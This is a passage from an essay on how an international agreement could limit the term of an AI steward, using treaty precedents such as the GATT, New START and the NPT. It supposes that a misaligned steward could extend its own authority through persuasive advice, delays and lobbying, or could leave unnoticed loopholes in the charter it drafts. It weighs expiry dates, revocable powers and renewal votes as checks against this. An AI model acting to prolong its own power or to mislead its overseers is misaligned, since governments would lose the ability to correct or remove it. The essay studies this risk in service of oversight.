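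Human institutions have the same tendency for more ordinary reasons. The GATT lasted for decades because nobody had to vote for it to continue, while its replacement needed new approvals. Its members also came to depend on it. Only four governments ever used the sixty-day exit (Nationalist China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia), all of them by 1953. The review conference that UN members agreed on in 1955 has still not met. Intelsat's members did replace their interim agreement, but a superintelligent steward, unlike a satellite, might have a preference about the outcome and be able to delay the talks.

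A misaligned steward would have a motive to prolong its term and could do so by giving reasonable-sounding advice about the dangers of a hurried transition. An aligned steward might give the same advice sincerely, and delegates who depended on the steward for analysis could not easily tell whether it was aligned.

#### Expiry dates

If the steward's authority has a fixed end date, government inaction ends that authority rather than prolonging it. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a term of five years, with a possible extension of two. Hard time limits have worked in international law. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty ended in February 2026. The United States' provisional seat in the Law of the Sea's mining authority also expired, in November 1998,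 because the country had not ratified the treaty.

But an expiry date does little if members can easily extend it. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its initial 25-year term indefinitely, which needed only a simple majority. MacAskill's Intelsat-based plan, written for Forethought, sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but has no rule for what happens if members miss it. A charter should therefore limit the number of extensions and return the steward's powers to governments on the final day.

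Finke also warns that a known end date lets interested parties concentrate their lobbying around it. The steward itself would be the best-informed lobbyist. The end date would also need a physical means of enforcement, such as keys that governments must renew to keep the data centres running.

#### Limited powers

States could give the interim steward only powers they could take back within weeks. It might rule on river disputes that both sides had brought to it and check biological laboratories' declarations for inconsistencies, while officials continued to license chips. Governments would keep their own staff and records for both of the steward's tasks, so they could manage without it.

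This is a better protection than an expiry date because it preserves the ability to use one. Its weakness is political, because the leading states would want an early bargain mainly to control the race for computing power, and an interim steward with no authority over chips would not give them that control.

#### Renewal votes

A charter can also require members to vote regularly on whether the steward continues. It matters a great deal whether a two-thirds majority is needed to remove the steward or to renew it. With 150 members, two-thirds is 100 votes, so a steward that wanted to stay would have to win over 51 governments to block removal. To secure renewal it would have to win over 100, and 51 opponents could end it.

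The risk of losing a vote also accumulates over repeated renewals. If each annual renewal had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, the steward would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. That independence is doubtful, though, because each year that hospitals and power grids rely on the steward's allocations makes the next renewal more likely, as the unused exits from the GATT suggest. A steward able to persuade 51 governments could perhaps persuade 100. The renewal rule is still clearly better, since it works against an unpopular steward or a merely ambitious host.

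#### An interim stage without a steward

The objection is strongest against switching the steward on before the inclusive stage, which the sequence does not require. Washington and Beijing could agree to halt larger training runs while the conference wrote the charter, much as MIRI's draft would do for a different purpose. Human inspectors could enforce the halt, so there would be no AI authority to become permanent. The halt would have to last 14 months if the charter took as long as the UN Charter, or four and a half years if it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators might also come to prefer the halt to the steward, a risk the charter's supporters would have to accept.

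### What AI could speed up

AI systems could do much of the written work. They could produce a complete draft with variants, compare the language versions, and show a small delegation within minutes how an amendment to one article affects the rest. Preparing drafts in advance saved time even before computers. New Zealand's delegates credited the speed of the League's last Assembly partly to the draft resolutions that British officials had brought. Delegates at San Francisco had more than 5,000 documents to consider, which would no longer be much of an obstacle with AI help.

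AI would save a modest amount of calendar time. The meetings at Dumbarton Oaks and San Francisco took 109 of the 429 days between the first talks and the UN Charter's entry into force. If AI had halved the length of the meetings, it would have saved about 55 days, an eighth of the total. The hardest questions at both meetings were about power. A drafting tool would not have persuaded Stalin to give up a veto over sanctions, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a veto over discussion after a conversation in Moscow.

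AI might help more with verification. It could search satellite images, power use and customs records for undeclared data centres. It could also test the candidate steward around the clock while governments ratified, which would shorten the period between entry into force and a working steward. However, each side would have to trust the system doing the checks. An American model's finding that China had declared all its data centres would not reassure China about American ones, so both countries would want to run their own checks and let people examine any disagreement.

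Unequal access to AI could make the conference less fair. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that American intelligence read other delegations' cables during the San Francisco conference, which gave the United States an advantage. The leading states would have the best models for drafting, prediction and spying. If an AI closely related to the proposed steward wrote the charter, it might also leave loopholes that no human reader noticed. Delegations would need AI tools from several developers and enough time to read the text themselves.

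Some stages have to take as long as people need. AI can prepare the briefings for a Senate hearing, but 67 senators still have to be willing to vote yes, and their voters may want to hear the arguments first. China's Standing Committee could meet early, but only once the Party's leaders had decided. Some countries may have to hold a referendum or amend their constitutions. The Senate approved the UN Charter very quickly, and James wonders whether the haste made it easier for members of both parties to object later to features they had not fully discussed.
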